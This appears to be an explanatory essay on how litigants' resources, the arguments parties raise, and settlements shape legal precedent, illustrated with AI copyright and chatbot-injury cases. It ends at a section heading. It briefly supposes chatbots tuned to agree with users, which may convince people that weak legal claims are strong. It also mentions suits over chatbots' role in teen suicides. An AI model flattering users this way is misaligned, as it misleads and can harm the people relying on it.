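*Litigant Resources and the Evolution of Legal Precedent* (2009) presents an economic model of how litigants' money affects court decisions. In the model, judges decide cases using the information that lawyers produce, and each side's budget limits how much its lawyers can produce. A party with more resources supplies more information and is therefore more likely to win. If litigation becomes more expensive relative to the parties' budgets, judges have less information. The amount of information also determines how much outcomes vary.

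The model then adds stare decisis, the practice of following earlier decisions. The parties to a case pay for the arguments, but the resulting rule also applies to later litigants who had no part in it, an effect economists call an externality. A one-shotter has no reason to spend extra to benefit later litigants, so she spends less than they would want. The paper concludes that where one side has persistently greater resources, the law is likely to develop in that side's favour.

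A much simpler invented example shows why the word "persistently" matters. Suppose each plaintiff's chance of winning is the average of two numbers. One is the previous plaintiff's chance, which stands for existing precedent. The other is her share of what both sides spend on her case. Keller, the first plaintiff, starts with an inherited figure of 50 percent. She spends $100,000 and the company spends $300,000, so her share is 25 percent and her chance is 37.5 percent. Later plaintiffs either face the same three-to-one disadvantage or match the company's spending.

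| Plaintiff | Every plaintiff outspent three to one | Only Keller outspent |
|---|---|---|
| Keller | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Second | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| Third | 28.1% | 46.9% |
| Fourth | 26.6% | 48.4% |
| Fifth | 25.8% | 49.2% |

In this example, one badly funded case does little lasting damage, but a series of them pushes plaintiffs' chances of winning down towards 25 percent. If the first two plaintiffs are outspent and the third spends as much as the company, she still has only a 41 percent chance, because their losses count against her.

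Unlike precedent in the model, a binding appellate ruling doesn't fade as better-funded plaintiffs arrive. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings would also invest less as the odds worsened, which would widen the spending gap. But judges and their clerks research the law themselves, and outside groups can file briefs. A judge can find a relevant decision that Keller's lawyer missed but can't run her own tests on the chatbot, so the model's central assumption is more plausible for facts than for law.

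### What the studies found

Wheeler, Cartwright, Kagan and Friedman looked for Galanter's pattern in a sample of 5,904 cases that 16 state supreme courts decided between 1870 and 1970 (*Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, 1987). They classed the parties by type and economic strength, then compared results when a stronger party faced a weaker one. Appeals courts uphold lower courts more often than they reverse them, so the party that won below has an advantage on appeal. To allow for this, the researchers took the rate at which each kind of party won its own appeals and subtracted the rate at which opponents won appeals against it. By this measure, stronger parties had an average advantage of about 5 percentage points.

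That advantage is small and hard to interpret. State supreme courts increasingly chose their own cases over the period and may have preferred close ones, where a difference in resources might show up only faintly. Settlement could have raised or lowered the figure, depending on which side was more eager to avoid a ruling.

Songer, Sheehan and Haire found a bigger gap in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (1999), a study of published federal appeals court decisions from 1925 to 1988. Repeat players with strong organisations behind them were much more likely to win than one-shotters with few resources, and the advantage stayed steady over the 64 years. It also remained after the researchers controlled for the judges' ideology, so friendly judges are unlikely to explain it. But they had no independent measure of how strong each case was. The most successful repeat player, the federal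 government, has excellent lawyers and also chooses its appeals carefully, since the Solicitor General, its chief advocate in the Supreme Court, has to approve them. Its high win rate on appeal could come from the quality of its lawyers or from its choice of cases.

McGuire came closer to isolating the effect of lawyers in *Repeat Players in the Supreme Court* (1995). He found that the side with the more experienced Supreme Court advocate was more likely to win, regardless of the kind of client. But experienced advocates can turn down hopeless cases, and a study of past decisions can't fully correct for that.

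Random assignment can separate the effect of offering a lawyer from the strength of the case. If a lottery decides who is offered a lawyer, the two groups' cases should be equally strong on average, so any difference in results beyond chance comes from the offer. Greiner and Pattanayak ran such a lottery for *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012), with a student legal aid office at Harvard that had more requests than it could handle. The 207 participants were in disputes over unemployment benefits. Of those offered representation, 76 percent won, compared with 72 percent of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The offer also slowed the cases down.

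The same researchers, with Hennessy, got a very different result in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), a study of 129 eviction cases in a Massachusetts district court. All the tenants received limited help, such as instruction in filling in the court forms, and a lottery decided which of them were also offered a lawyer for the whole case. About two-thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the rest. Those offered a lawyer also received payments or rent waivers worth an average of 9.4 months' rent, compared with 1.9 months for the others.

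Several differences between the trials could explain this. In unemployment hearings, the official questions the witnesses and knows the rules, and most claimants in the study won without being offered a lawyer, so a lawyer had little to add. In eviction court, a tenant who doesn't know that broken heating can be a defence may never mention it. The legal aid office in the eviction study had also sought out tenants it believed a lawyer could help, and the researchers limited their conclusion to clients recruited that way. In a companion trial in a Massachusetts housing court, where the comparison group could get a lawyer's help for the day of the hearing, they found no clear benefit from full representation.

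These trials can separate the effect of lawyers from the strength of the case, which the appellate studies can't do. They don't show what an extra million dollars of expert evidence would do, and none of their cases was likely to set a precedent. The contrast between the trials suggests that lawyers matter most when the decision-maker leaves the parties to find the facts and raise the issues. An American judge hearing a chatbot injury suit leaves both to the parties, so the quality of Keller's lawyers probably matters a great deal, though this is a guess from much smaller disputes.

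### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*

The first federal appeals ruling on AI training and fair use came in a case between Thomson Reuters, a large, experienced litigant, and Ross, a company that had already closed. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each court opinion. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. Its search engine answered plain-language legal questions with passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns.

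Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes how Ross trained its AI. Ross hired LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers and a subcontractor drew thousands of the questions from Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" answer was most often the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote. According to the law firm Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026), Thomson Reuters argued that Ross acted in bad faith by going to LegalEase only after Thomson Reuters had refused it a licence.

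Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross shut its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). By Ross's account, the suit removed a competitor from the market about two years before any judge ruled on fair use.

In *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Bibas reversed his own 2023 ruling and granted Thomson Reuters most of what it had asked for. One of Ross's experts had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but not the underlying opinions. Bibas compared the texts himself and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of those headnotes had been copied. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he needed no expert to judge the similarity because he was himself an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes.

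Ross had considerable legal help for the appeal. Law360 lists five lawyers from White & Case and three from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman for Ross, against a Thomson Reuters team from Kirkland & Ellis and the Delaware firm Morris Nichols. Law360's case tracker, *Thompson Reuters Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, reports that nearly a dozen outside briefs supported Ross. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, filed one jointly with the Internet Archive and two library associations.

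At the June 2026 hearing, the judges spent much of their time on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw, as Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported for the news service MLex. Ross conceded that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler (2026).

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the ruling for Thomson Reuters. It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair. Copyright requires little originality, and the editors met the test by choosing which point each headnote would cover and which facts to include. The court found Ross's use "minimally transformative at best", meaning that it barely gave the material a new purpose (TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). Ross never showed headnotes to its customers, but the judges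 treated training as an intermediate step towards a legal research service much like Westlaw.

The judges also took care to limit their ruling. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned existing passages from opinions. Because this was an interlocutory appeal, the court largely confined itself to the two questions Bibas had sent to it. It didn't decide whether Westlaw's indexing system was original, because Ross had never argued the point. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but many of the large generative AI suits are in California and New York. Still, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected others to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

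Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong and did fair use a disservice. Merger is the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The merger objection has some force, because Westlaw told its editors to generally follow the court's language, and there are only so many accurate ways to restate a point of law in 800 characters. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) of the Copyright Alliance, which speaks for copyright owners, welcomed the court's reasoning as a warning to much bigger companies. Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, complaining that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*).

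### Whether resources decided it

The case fits Galanter's account only in part. A repeat player did beat a start-up that the lawsuit had helped to close. But by the time of the appeal, Ross's lawyers were as capable as Thomson Reuters's, and outside groups had added arguments that Ross might not have made itself. Thomson Reuters had also been the richer party in 2023, when the same judge largely refused its requests for summary judgment, so its wealth can't explain why he changed his mind.

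Much of the evidence damaging to Ross came from Ross itself. Its advertisements compared its product with Westlaw, its executives hoped customers would substitute one for the other, and some law firms did switch. Spending more money on lawyers and experts in the appeal would not have changed that evidence. In her summary of the court's reasons at the start of the opinion, Montgomery-Reeves relies on direct competition and similar purpose, and she mentions neither the refused licence nor how either side conducted the case.

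A ruling from the same court five months earlier supports the same conclusion. ASTM, which writes technical standards, sued UpCodes, which runs a searchable database of building codes, for republishing ASTM standards word for word. ASTM was the more experienced litigant, having already spent years in court against Public.Resource.Org over its copying of ASTM standards. Yet the Third Circuit held that UpCodes had probably shown fair use. Sterne Kessler attributes the result to ASTM's failure to prove that the copying had taken away its market, and thought Thomson Reuters had a stronger case on that point. Together the two cases suggest that evidence of market harm mattered more to the outcomes than wealth did, though neither proves that resources are irrelevant.

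Companies such as OpenAI say that their models turn training material into something new. Ross probably couldn't make that argument as easily, because its system was not generative and returned passages from existing opinions. But Ross lost even though its answers contained no Westlaw text, and some generative AI companies can't claim that their models' output is free of the material they copied. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists two other differences between the case and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Legal summaries are less creative than most of the works in those suits, which should have helped Ross, but Ross competed more directly with the owner of the material, which hurt it.

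Ross's lack of money may have mattered more before the appeal. A company still in business could have commissioned research on whether its product enlarged the market for legal research, or redesigned its training to avoid the headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves repeatedly calls the evidence "undisputed", and no one can say how much of it a richer defendant would have disputed. Ross chose not to contest on appeal that LegalEase had copied headnotes or that Ross was responsible for what LegalEase did. Those may have been sensible concessions by good lawyers, or the result of a record that a struggling company had been unable to improve.

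The order in which cases reached the appeals courts also mattered, and money explains only part of it. Thomson Reuters can't have picked Ross as a test case for generative AI, because it sued more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Both parties later asked for an early appeal, which put their dispute before the Third Circuit ahead of the suits against the large AI companies. As a result, the first appellate judges to consider AI training saw a defendant that had copied from a direct competitor and no longer had a product to defend. A suit against a wealthy AI company on nearly the same facts would show most clearly what resources changed, but no appeals court has decided one yet.

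## How arguments and evidence limit what a court can decide

The court left one question in the Ross appeal undecided only because Ross's lawyers had never argued it. American judges normally decide only the questions the parties raise, a rule called party presentation. They answer those questions based on the facts the parties allege and, later, the evidence they submit. A lawyer who leaves out a good argument, or makes it without evidence, can lose a case that another lawyer would have won on the same events.

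### Raising a question in time

The Supreme Court has enforced party presentation strictly in recent years. In *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), an immigration consultant argued that a criminal law could not constitutionally apply to what she had done. According to the text on FindLaw, the appeals judges invited three outside groups to argue instead whether the law restricted so much speech that it was invalid for everyone, and then held that it was. The Supreme Court threw out the ruling because courts should be a "neutral arbiter of matters the parties present".

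In *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed an appeals court for granting a convicted murderer a new trial based on a claim he never made. In May 2026, it reversed the same appeals court for the same reason in a dispute over a speech policy for immigration judges (Mealey's, *Supreme Court Reverses Ruling In Immigration Judges' Speech Policy Dispute*, 2026).

A party that fails to raise an argument in time forfeits it. A party that deliberately gives one up waives it, though judges often use "waiver" for both. To preserve an argument, a lawyer has to make it in the trial court and again in the opening brief on appeal. Suppose Keller's lawyer sues only over the chatbot's design, and argues for the first time on appeal that the company should have warned her. The appeals judges would probably refuse to consider the new argument. Their ruling would then set no rule about warnings,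 even if that was her strongest argument.

Judges sometimes consider issues the parties didn't raise. They must check for themselves that they have the power to hear a case, including whether the plaintiff has standing. On other issues, JD Supra's *Party Presentation At The Supreme Court* says that for nearly every example of a party neglecting an issue, there is one of a court reaching a neglected issue. Little's *Party presentation* asks whether the Supreme Court has created a "mysterious new rule". A sympathetic judge may consider an argument that a lawyer missed, but the lawyer can't count on it.

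### Alleging and proving the facts

A plaintiff has to state her facts before she has seen any of the defendant's evidence. Since *Twombly* and *Iqbal*, federal judges have read a complaint in two steps. They set aside statements that only assert a legal conclusion, such as "the product was defective". They then ask whether the remaining facts, if true, make it plausible that the defendant broke the law. Plausible means more than possible, but not necessarily probable. The plaintiffs in *Twombly* accused regional telephone companies of agreeing not to compete, mainly because the companies had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court found this insufficient, since each company could have had its own reasons for staying out.

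A federal judge would dismiss Keller's complaint if it said only that the chatbot was unreasonably dangerous. It would have a much better chance if it quoted the conversations about her medication and alleged that the company had tuned the chatbot to agree with users. Her lawyer has to think of that allegation, and find some public basis for it, before the company hands over a single document. (California's state courts, which have the main group of ChatGPT injury suits, follow their own pleading rules.)

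At summary judgment, the parties can no longer rely on allegations alone. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, and the burden of production determines who must bring evidence on a point. A plaintiff like Keller usually has both burdens. In a copyright case, fair use is a defence, so the AI company has the burden of persuasion. But if the company brings evidence that its copying did not harm the market for the work, the copyright owner generally has to answer with evidence of harm or lose that point.

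### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta over the training of its Llama language models. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of their books from shadow libraries, websites that offer works for free without the copyright owners' permission. Both sides asked for summary judgment on fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta on 25 June.

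Chhabria found Meta's use of the books highly transformative, meaning that it had a very different purpose from the books themselves. People read the books for entertainment or education, while Llama edits emails, translates and writes code. This weighed heavily in Meta's favour, so the authors could win only by showing clear harm to the market for their books, the factor he considered most important. He looked at three kinds of harm.

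The evidence ruled out the possibility that readers could get the books from Llama without paying. Even with prompts designed to make the model repeat its training data, neither side's expert could extract more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. The authors' expert agreed that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of them. Chhabria contrasted this with the Google Books litigation, where an appeals court had found fair use although users could see scattered snippets adding up to as much as 16 percent of a book.

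The authors mainly argued that Meta had cost them licence fees by harming the market for books as training data. There was some evidence of such a market, since Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences before it turned to shadow libraries. Chhabria rejected the argument on legal grounds, so more evidence would not have helped. He reasoned that anyone who copies without permission has failed to pay for a licence, so if lost fees counted as market harm, the market-harm factor would favour the copyright owner in every case.

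Judge Chhabria thought the authors suing Meta could have won with market dilution, the theory that AI output harms authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if it copies none of their writing. People could use Llama to write romance novels or gardening guides in a fraction of the usual time and sell them in competition with the books it was trained on. Meta and a group of law professors objected that copyright does not protect authors against competition from works that copy nothing. Chhabria answered that a machine-written romance still substitutes for a human-written one when a reader buys it instead. He did not think the lack of precedent settled the question, because no earlier fair use case had involved a tool that could produce millions of competing works.

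The authors had barely argued it. Dilution appeared neither in their complaint nor in their own motion for summary judgment. At the hearing, according to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025), Chhabria himself repeatedly asked whether AI content could flood the market. In their written response to Meta, the authors had referred briefly to an expert report that mentioned articles about AI-written books on Amazon. Chhabria listed what they still had not shown:

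- whether Llama, as opposed to some other model, could write such books or soon would
- whether those books competed with the ones these thirteen authors had written
- how many sales the competition took, and whether it would take more in future
- how much worse Llama would be at writing books if Meta had not trained it on copyrighted ones

Meta had the burden of persuasion, and Judge Chhabria accepted that it had not proved its copying could never do harm. But Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales in the period shortly after Llama 3's release, and the authors had no data to rebut this. They asked Chhabria to infer harm, as another court had done in a case about a website that gave away complete digital copies of books, but he refused. That court only had to assume that some readers would take a free copy of the same book. Chhabria would have had to assume that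 people would use Llama to write books, that readers would choose those books over these authors' books in particular, and that the copyrighted training data had made the difference.

Chhabria wrote that the ruling established only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments and failed to develop a record" for the right one. He acknowledged that his conclusion on market harm "may be in significant tension with reality". He would have sent the question to a jury if the plaintiffs had produced any evidence of dilution that jurors could rely on.

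The weak record also affected the authors' claim that Meta had stripped copyright notices from their books. In a separate order, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Chhabria dismissed that claim because he had already found the copying to be fair use on the evidence before him.

The ruling binds only the thirteen authors. They had sued on behalf of everyone whose work had trained Llama, but Judge Chhabria accepted Meta's proposal to rule on fair use before deciding whether to certify the class. Meta avoided the expense of litigating against a class but gave up the chance of a ruling that would have stopped other authors from suing. Although Meta won, Chhabria wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission will be illegal in many circumstances. That statement does not bind anyone either. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, in *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey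 v. Meta* (2025), described his similar remarks about dilution as dicta.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Two days earlier, another judge in the same district had taken the opposite view of the law on dilution. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), three authors sued Anthropic over the training of its Claude models. Judge William Alsup wrote that they argued only "generically" that training would lead to an explosion of competing works. He assumed they were right about the facts but held that it made no difference, because teaching schoolchildren to write well also produces competing works, and copyright law does not protect authors from that. He ruled that training Claude on their books was fair use.

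In his *Kadrey* opinion, Chhabria criticised Alsup's comparison, arguing that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product with which one person can generate countless books. On Alsup's view of the law, no sales data could have helped the *Bartz* plaintiffs, so they lost nothing by arguing market dilution in general terms. If the *Kadrey* plaintiffs had produced such data, Chhabria might have let a jury decide the issue.

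The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did better with pirated books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites and argued that it had used them only for training. The plaintiffs argued that building a permanent library was a second use. They had documents in which employees wrote of wanting "all the books in the world" and of keeping them "forever", and Anthropic had kept copies it had decided not to use for training. Alsup treated the library as a separate use and held that it was not fair use. He found that the pirated copies had displaced sales one for one. Anthropic later bought and scanned millions of printed books, and he held that scanning those was fair use.

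Alsup also counted it against Anthropic when evidence was missing, because the company had asked for summary judgment. Anthropic had given the authors a spreadsheet of what went into its training data, then taken it back, and it had not told the court which copies it had used for training. At the hearing, its lawyer said that a research purpose did not entitle anyone to take any textbook they wanted, and Alsup quoted the remark in ruling against the company. He left the dispute over the pirated library for trial, and Anthropic settled for about $1.5 billion, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*.

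The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* also complained about piracy, and one reason they fared worse is that they had less evidence. They said Meta had downloaded copies that it never used for training, but the employee they relied on did not know whether it had, and two others said they were unaware of any such copies. Chhabria also disagreed with Alsup about the law, holding that he had to judge a download by its eventual purpose. Since Meta had downloaded the books to train Llama, he considered the downloading transformative too.

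| Argument | *Kadrey* | *Bartz* | Could better evidence have helped the authors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reproduces the books | Failed on the facts | Authors did not make it | Only if the models really did so |
| Lost licence fees | Failed on the law | Failed on the law | No |
| Market dilution | Failed for lack of evidence | Failed on the law | Yes in *Kadrey*, no in *Bartz* |
| Pirated copies | Failed on the law and the evidence | Succeeded for the permanent library | Possibly in *Kadrey* |

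### How much of this was skill

The dilution arguments come close to a test of how much legal skill matters. Two groups of authors made much the same claim in the same month with little evidence, but better preparation would have helped before only one of the judges. How much a lawyer's work helps depends on what the judge thinks the law is, and nobody could have known that in advance on so new a question. Because the judges disagreed, the two cases can't show how much of the difference in results came from the lawyers. An appeals court would have to decide which judge was right.

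Chhabria's remark about "the wrong arguments" may also be too hard on the lawyers. The plaintiffs were not short of lawyers. *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) lists some from two firms as well as Matthew Butterick on its first page, and refers to others. The lawyers' emphasis on licence fees was reasonable at the time, because four months before *Kadrey*, Judge Bibas had counted harm to a potential market for AI training data in Thomson Reuters's favour. They could have argued dilution as well, but no ruling in an AI case had yet shown that it was the theory to spend money on.

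Better lawyers might not have found evidence of market dilution either. Chhabria thought that AI-written books would do little harm to well-known authors, whose readers want a book by that particular person, and most of these plaintiffs were well known. He thought the harm would be greater for little-known writers, and for gardening guides or typical romance and spy novels. On that reasoning, the plaintiffs' fame was one of the weaknesses in their case. A lawyer who had recruited thirteen writers of gardening books could have lost the same argument on licence fees and still reached a jury on dilution.

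### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

In the next case, the plaintiff chose the legal question himself. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine that made a picture titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". In May 2019 he applied to the US Copyright Office to register the picture, listing the machine as its author and himself as its owner, and stating that the machine had created it autonomously. The Office refused because no human had created the work. Thaler twice asked it to reconsider, each time agreeing that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship". He argued that the law should not require human authorship.

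When Thaler sued, he added the argument that the picture qualified for copyright because he had instructed and directed the machine. The trial judge held that he had waived this argument by telling the Copyright Office the opposite. On appeal, he argued at length that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but he challenged the finding of waiver in only one sentence, which said that the judge had misunderstood the record. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, called that sentence a "bare and conclusory assertion" and declined to consider whether he was the author.

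That left the court with the easier question of whether a machine can be the author of a work under the Copyright Act. The judges held that it can't. The Act ties the length of copyright to the author's life, gives rights to the author's widow or children, and requires a signature to transfer ownership. None of these provisions makes much sense for a machine. The court did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author, or how much a person must contribute when using AI. It called the second dispute "neither here nor there" because Thaler had listed the machine as the sole author.

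The D.C. Circuit said that its rule does not bar copyright in works people make with the help of AI, but it did not say how much help is too much. Far more people will need an answer to that question than to the one the court decided. For example, an illustrator who writes fifty prompts and picks one image wants to know whether she owns it. Goodwin's *DC Circuit Holds That AI Cannot Be an Author Under Copyright Law* (2025) lists Thaler's own claim to authorship among the questions that remain unanswered. He might have had an argument to make, because according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case*, he gave his system prompts, though he did not edit what it produced.

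Thaler probably chose this framing deliberately. If he had claimed from the start to be the author, the Copyright Office could have decided the application without considering whether a machine can be one, which was the question he wanted a court to answer. He kept the same framing in his Supreme Court petition, where he asked whether copyright can cover AI output "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person", according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*. The government urged the justices to turn the case down, while groups on both sides of the debate asked them to clarify the law, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). On 2 March 2026 the Court declined to hear the case and gave no reasons (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship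 claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The refusal leaves the lower court's ruling in force but does not endorse it.

### Suing without a lawyer

Thaler and the authors all had lawyers. A growing share of plaintiffs in federal court have none, and many of them now seem to use generative AI to write their complaints. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026) covers about 2.8 million civil suits filed between fiscal years 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.33 percent of the suits before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and 16.94 percent afterwards, reaching 22.3 percent in the final quarter of the data. Their average rose from 4,152 suits a quarter to 6,423, while plaintiffs with lawyers filed about 3 percent fewer.

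Their share was almost flat before ChatGPT, then climbed by about three percentage points a year, which would fit a gradually spreading technology. The increase remained after Cohen-Sasson controlled for the pandemic, the court district and the type of case. He does not claim that AI caused it, since other things changed over the same years. The share rose sharply in civil rights cases, from 28 to 36 percent, but hardly moved in intellectual property cases and fell in immigration cases.

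To look for AI's influence more directly, he scored 12,842 complaints from two categories with large increases. The score combined three features that researchers associate with AI prose: sentences of similar length, certain overused words and a varied vocabulary. He set a threshold using complaints from before ChatGPT, some of which also scored highly. Among complaints that plaintiffs wrote without a court form, the share above the threshold rose by 13.9 percentage points. Among those on court forms, which leave less room for AI prose, it rose by 4.3 points.

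He then compared what happened to the freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release:

| | AI-like complaints | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Ended in dismissal | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among clear judgments | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The AI-like complaints cited more law but did worse. Chance could easily explain the gap in win rates (three wins in 47 judgments against 28 in 333), but it is a less likely explanation for the gap in dismissals. One possible reason for the worse results is that a chatbot can add citations to a complaint far more easily than it can draw out the facts needed to meet the plausibility standard, and a judge looking for facts will give little credit for citations. Another possible reason is that people will file weaker claims if drafting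 takes almost no money or effort, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may persuade some of them that a weak claim is strong. Cohen-Sasson's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The outcome figures cover only finished cases, which may exaggerate the difference between AI-like complaints and the rest. AI-like complaints became more common throughout the period, so they are newer on average. Recent suits that have already finished probably ended quickly, and quick endings are often dismissals.

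Some people who once would not have been able to bring a case may still gain. Almost four in five of the AI-like complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with seven in ten of the others. If Keller could not find a lawyer, she could now sue by herself, and a court would see a dispute that previously would not have reached it. Judges read complaints from people without lawyers generously. But if a judge dismissed hers because it omitted the design of the chatbot, a company could cite that decision against someone with a much better complaint.

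### Can judges fill the gaps?

Judges can draw on more than the parties' arguments, because they do their own legal research and receive amicus briefs from outside groups. Both can improve a ruling. Once a party has raised an issue, a judge also has considerable freedom over how to resolve it. In *Bartz*, for example, Alsup accepted that scanning printed books was fair use, but for a narrower reason than Anthropic had offered.

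In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria received six amicus briefs, four of them supporting the authors. He described the authors' arguments on whether training was transformative as "much weaker" than those of the copyright professors who supported them. He did much of the work on dilution himself, developing the theory over several pages and answering Meta's objections to it. The authors still lost, because neither the judge nor the amici could supply the missing evidence about the authors' sales. Chhabria wrote that courts can't decide cases on their "general understanding" of a technology.

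Amicus briefs also have to stay within the issues that the parties have framed. Hanson Bridgett's *Amicus Briefs* (2020) suggested that *Sineneng-Smith* might have left these briefs less room to go beyond the parties' arguments. In that case, outside groups argued a question the parties had not raised, at the appeals court's invitation, and the Supreme Court still threw out the resulting decision.

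An appeals court can correct a mistake about the law without new evidence, but facts about a particular product or market normally have to come from the parties, who can question each other's experts. A publishers' association can explain in a brief why dilution should count, but the brief isn't evidence of how Llama affected sales of Rachel Louise Snyder's book on domestic violence.

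## Settling to avoid a ruling, and suing to obtain one

Stephen Thaler built his case around the question he wanted judges to answer, and other litigants take as much care to keep a question away from judges. Both select disputes because of the rule a court might make. Much selection happens without any such plan, as when an injured woman blames herself and doesn't sue, or a lawyer turns down a case because it is expensive. Thomson Reuters sued Ross before ChatGPT existed, and the lawsuit still shaped the law on AI training.

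Case selection is deliberate when a party acts in a way it would not if the ruling affected nobody else, such as overpaying to settle or suing for no money. Outsiders can rarely prove this, because a company that settles a strong claim to avoid a precedent looks much like one that settles to avoid a large award. The timing of a settlement and what it leaves unresolved can hint at the motive.

### Four settlements

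In January 2026, a Los Angeles court was about to try the first of thousands of suits claiming that social media companies had designed their apps to addict children. The plaintiff was a 19-year-old identified as KGM. According to The Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026), Snap settled with her the week before, and TikTok settled just as jury selection was due to start. Neither company disclosed what it paid. TikTok remained a defendant in the other personal injury suits. Meta and YouTube went to trial and lost. KGM may simply have had a strong claim against TikTok, but the timing suggests that TikTok also wanted to avoid being named in the first verdict.

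Character.AI and Google settled much earlier in the process, in the chatbot cases that began with *Garcia*. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway had refused to dismiss most of the mother's claims. She treated the app as a product and let the mother pursue Google as a component supplier. She accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words, but she was not ready to say that those words were speech. In January 2026 the companies reached a settlement in principle with families in several states. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the court filings contained no admission of liability.

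The settlement left Conway's order in place without review. If the companies had fought on, lost and appealed, the Eleventh Circuit might have upheld the order in a ruling that bound federal trial courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, or it might have reversed her. By settling, the companies gave up the chance of a reversal and ensured that the order would never bind another court, though plaintiffs' lawyers still cite it.

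It is unclear whether the companies settled for that reason. Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, contrasted their choice with that of the social media companies, which were then preparing for trial. But Character.AI had other reasons to settle. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating chatbots' effects on children, and the company had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. A trial over the death of a 14-year-old would also have brought terrible publicity, regardless of its effect on the law.

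The potential damages are enough to explain Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz*. Judge Alsup had held that keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use, and in July 2025 he allowed the authors to sue on behalf of other copyright owners. A court can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes. The settlement covers roughly 500,000 works, so a jury could have awarded anything from about $375 million to $75 billion. Most companies facing that range would settle even if the ruling could not influence any other case.

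Because of the settlement, neither side will ask the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, to review Alsup's opinion. His ruling on training, which favoured Anthropic and which an appeals court might have reversed, will stand, as will his ruling on piracy, which favoured copyright owners. A class settlement needs a judge's approval, so its terms are public, and lawyers in other copyright suits can start their negotiations from about $3,000 a book. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025, and the final decision was still pending that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025).

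Meta settled with state attorneys general in August 2026. More than 40 had sued the company, claiming that it designed Instagram and Facebook to addict children. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the settlement may only have encouraged the states, and two months later eight of them sued OpenAI on many of the same claims. Because Meta settled before a court decided its case, the states and OpenAI don't know which of those claims are legally valid, only that such claims can lead a large company to settle.

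### Arbitration and confidentiality

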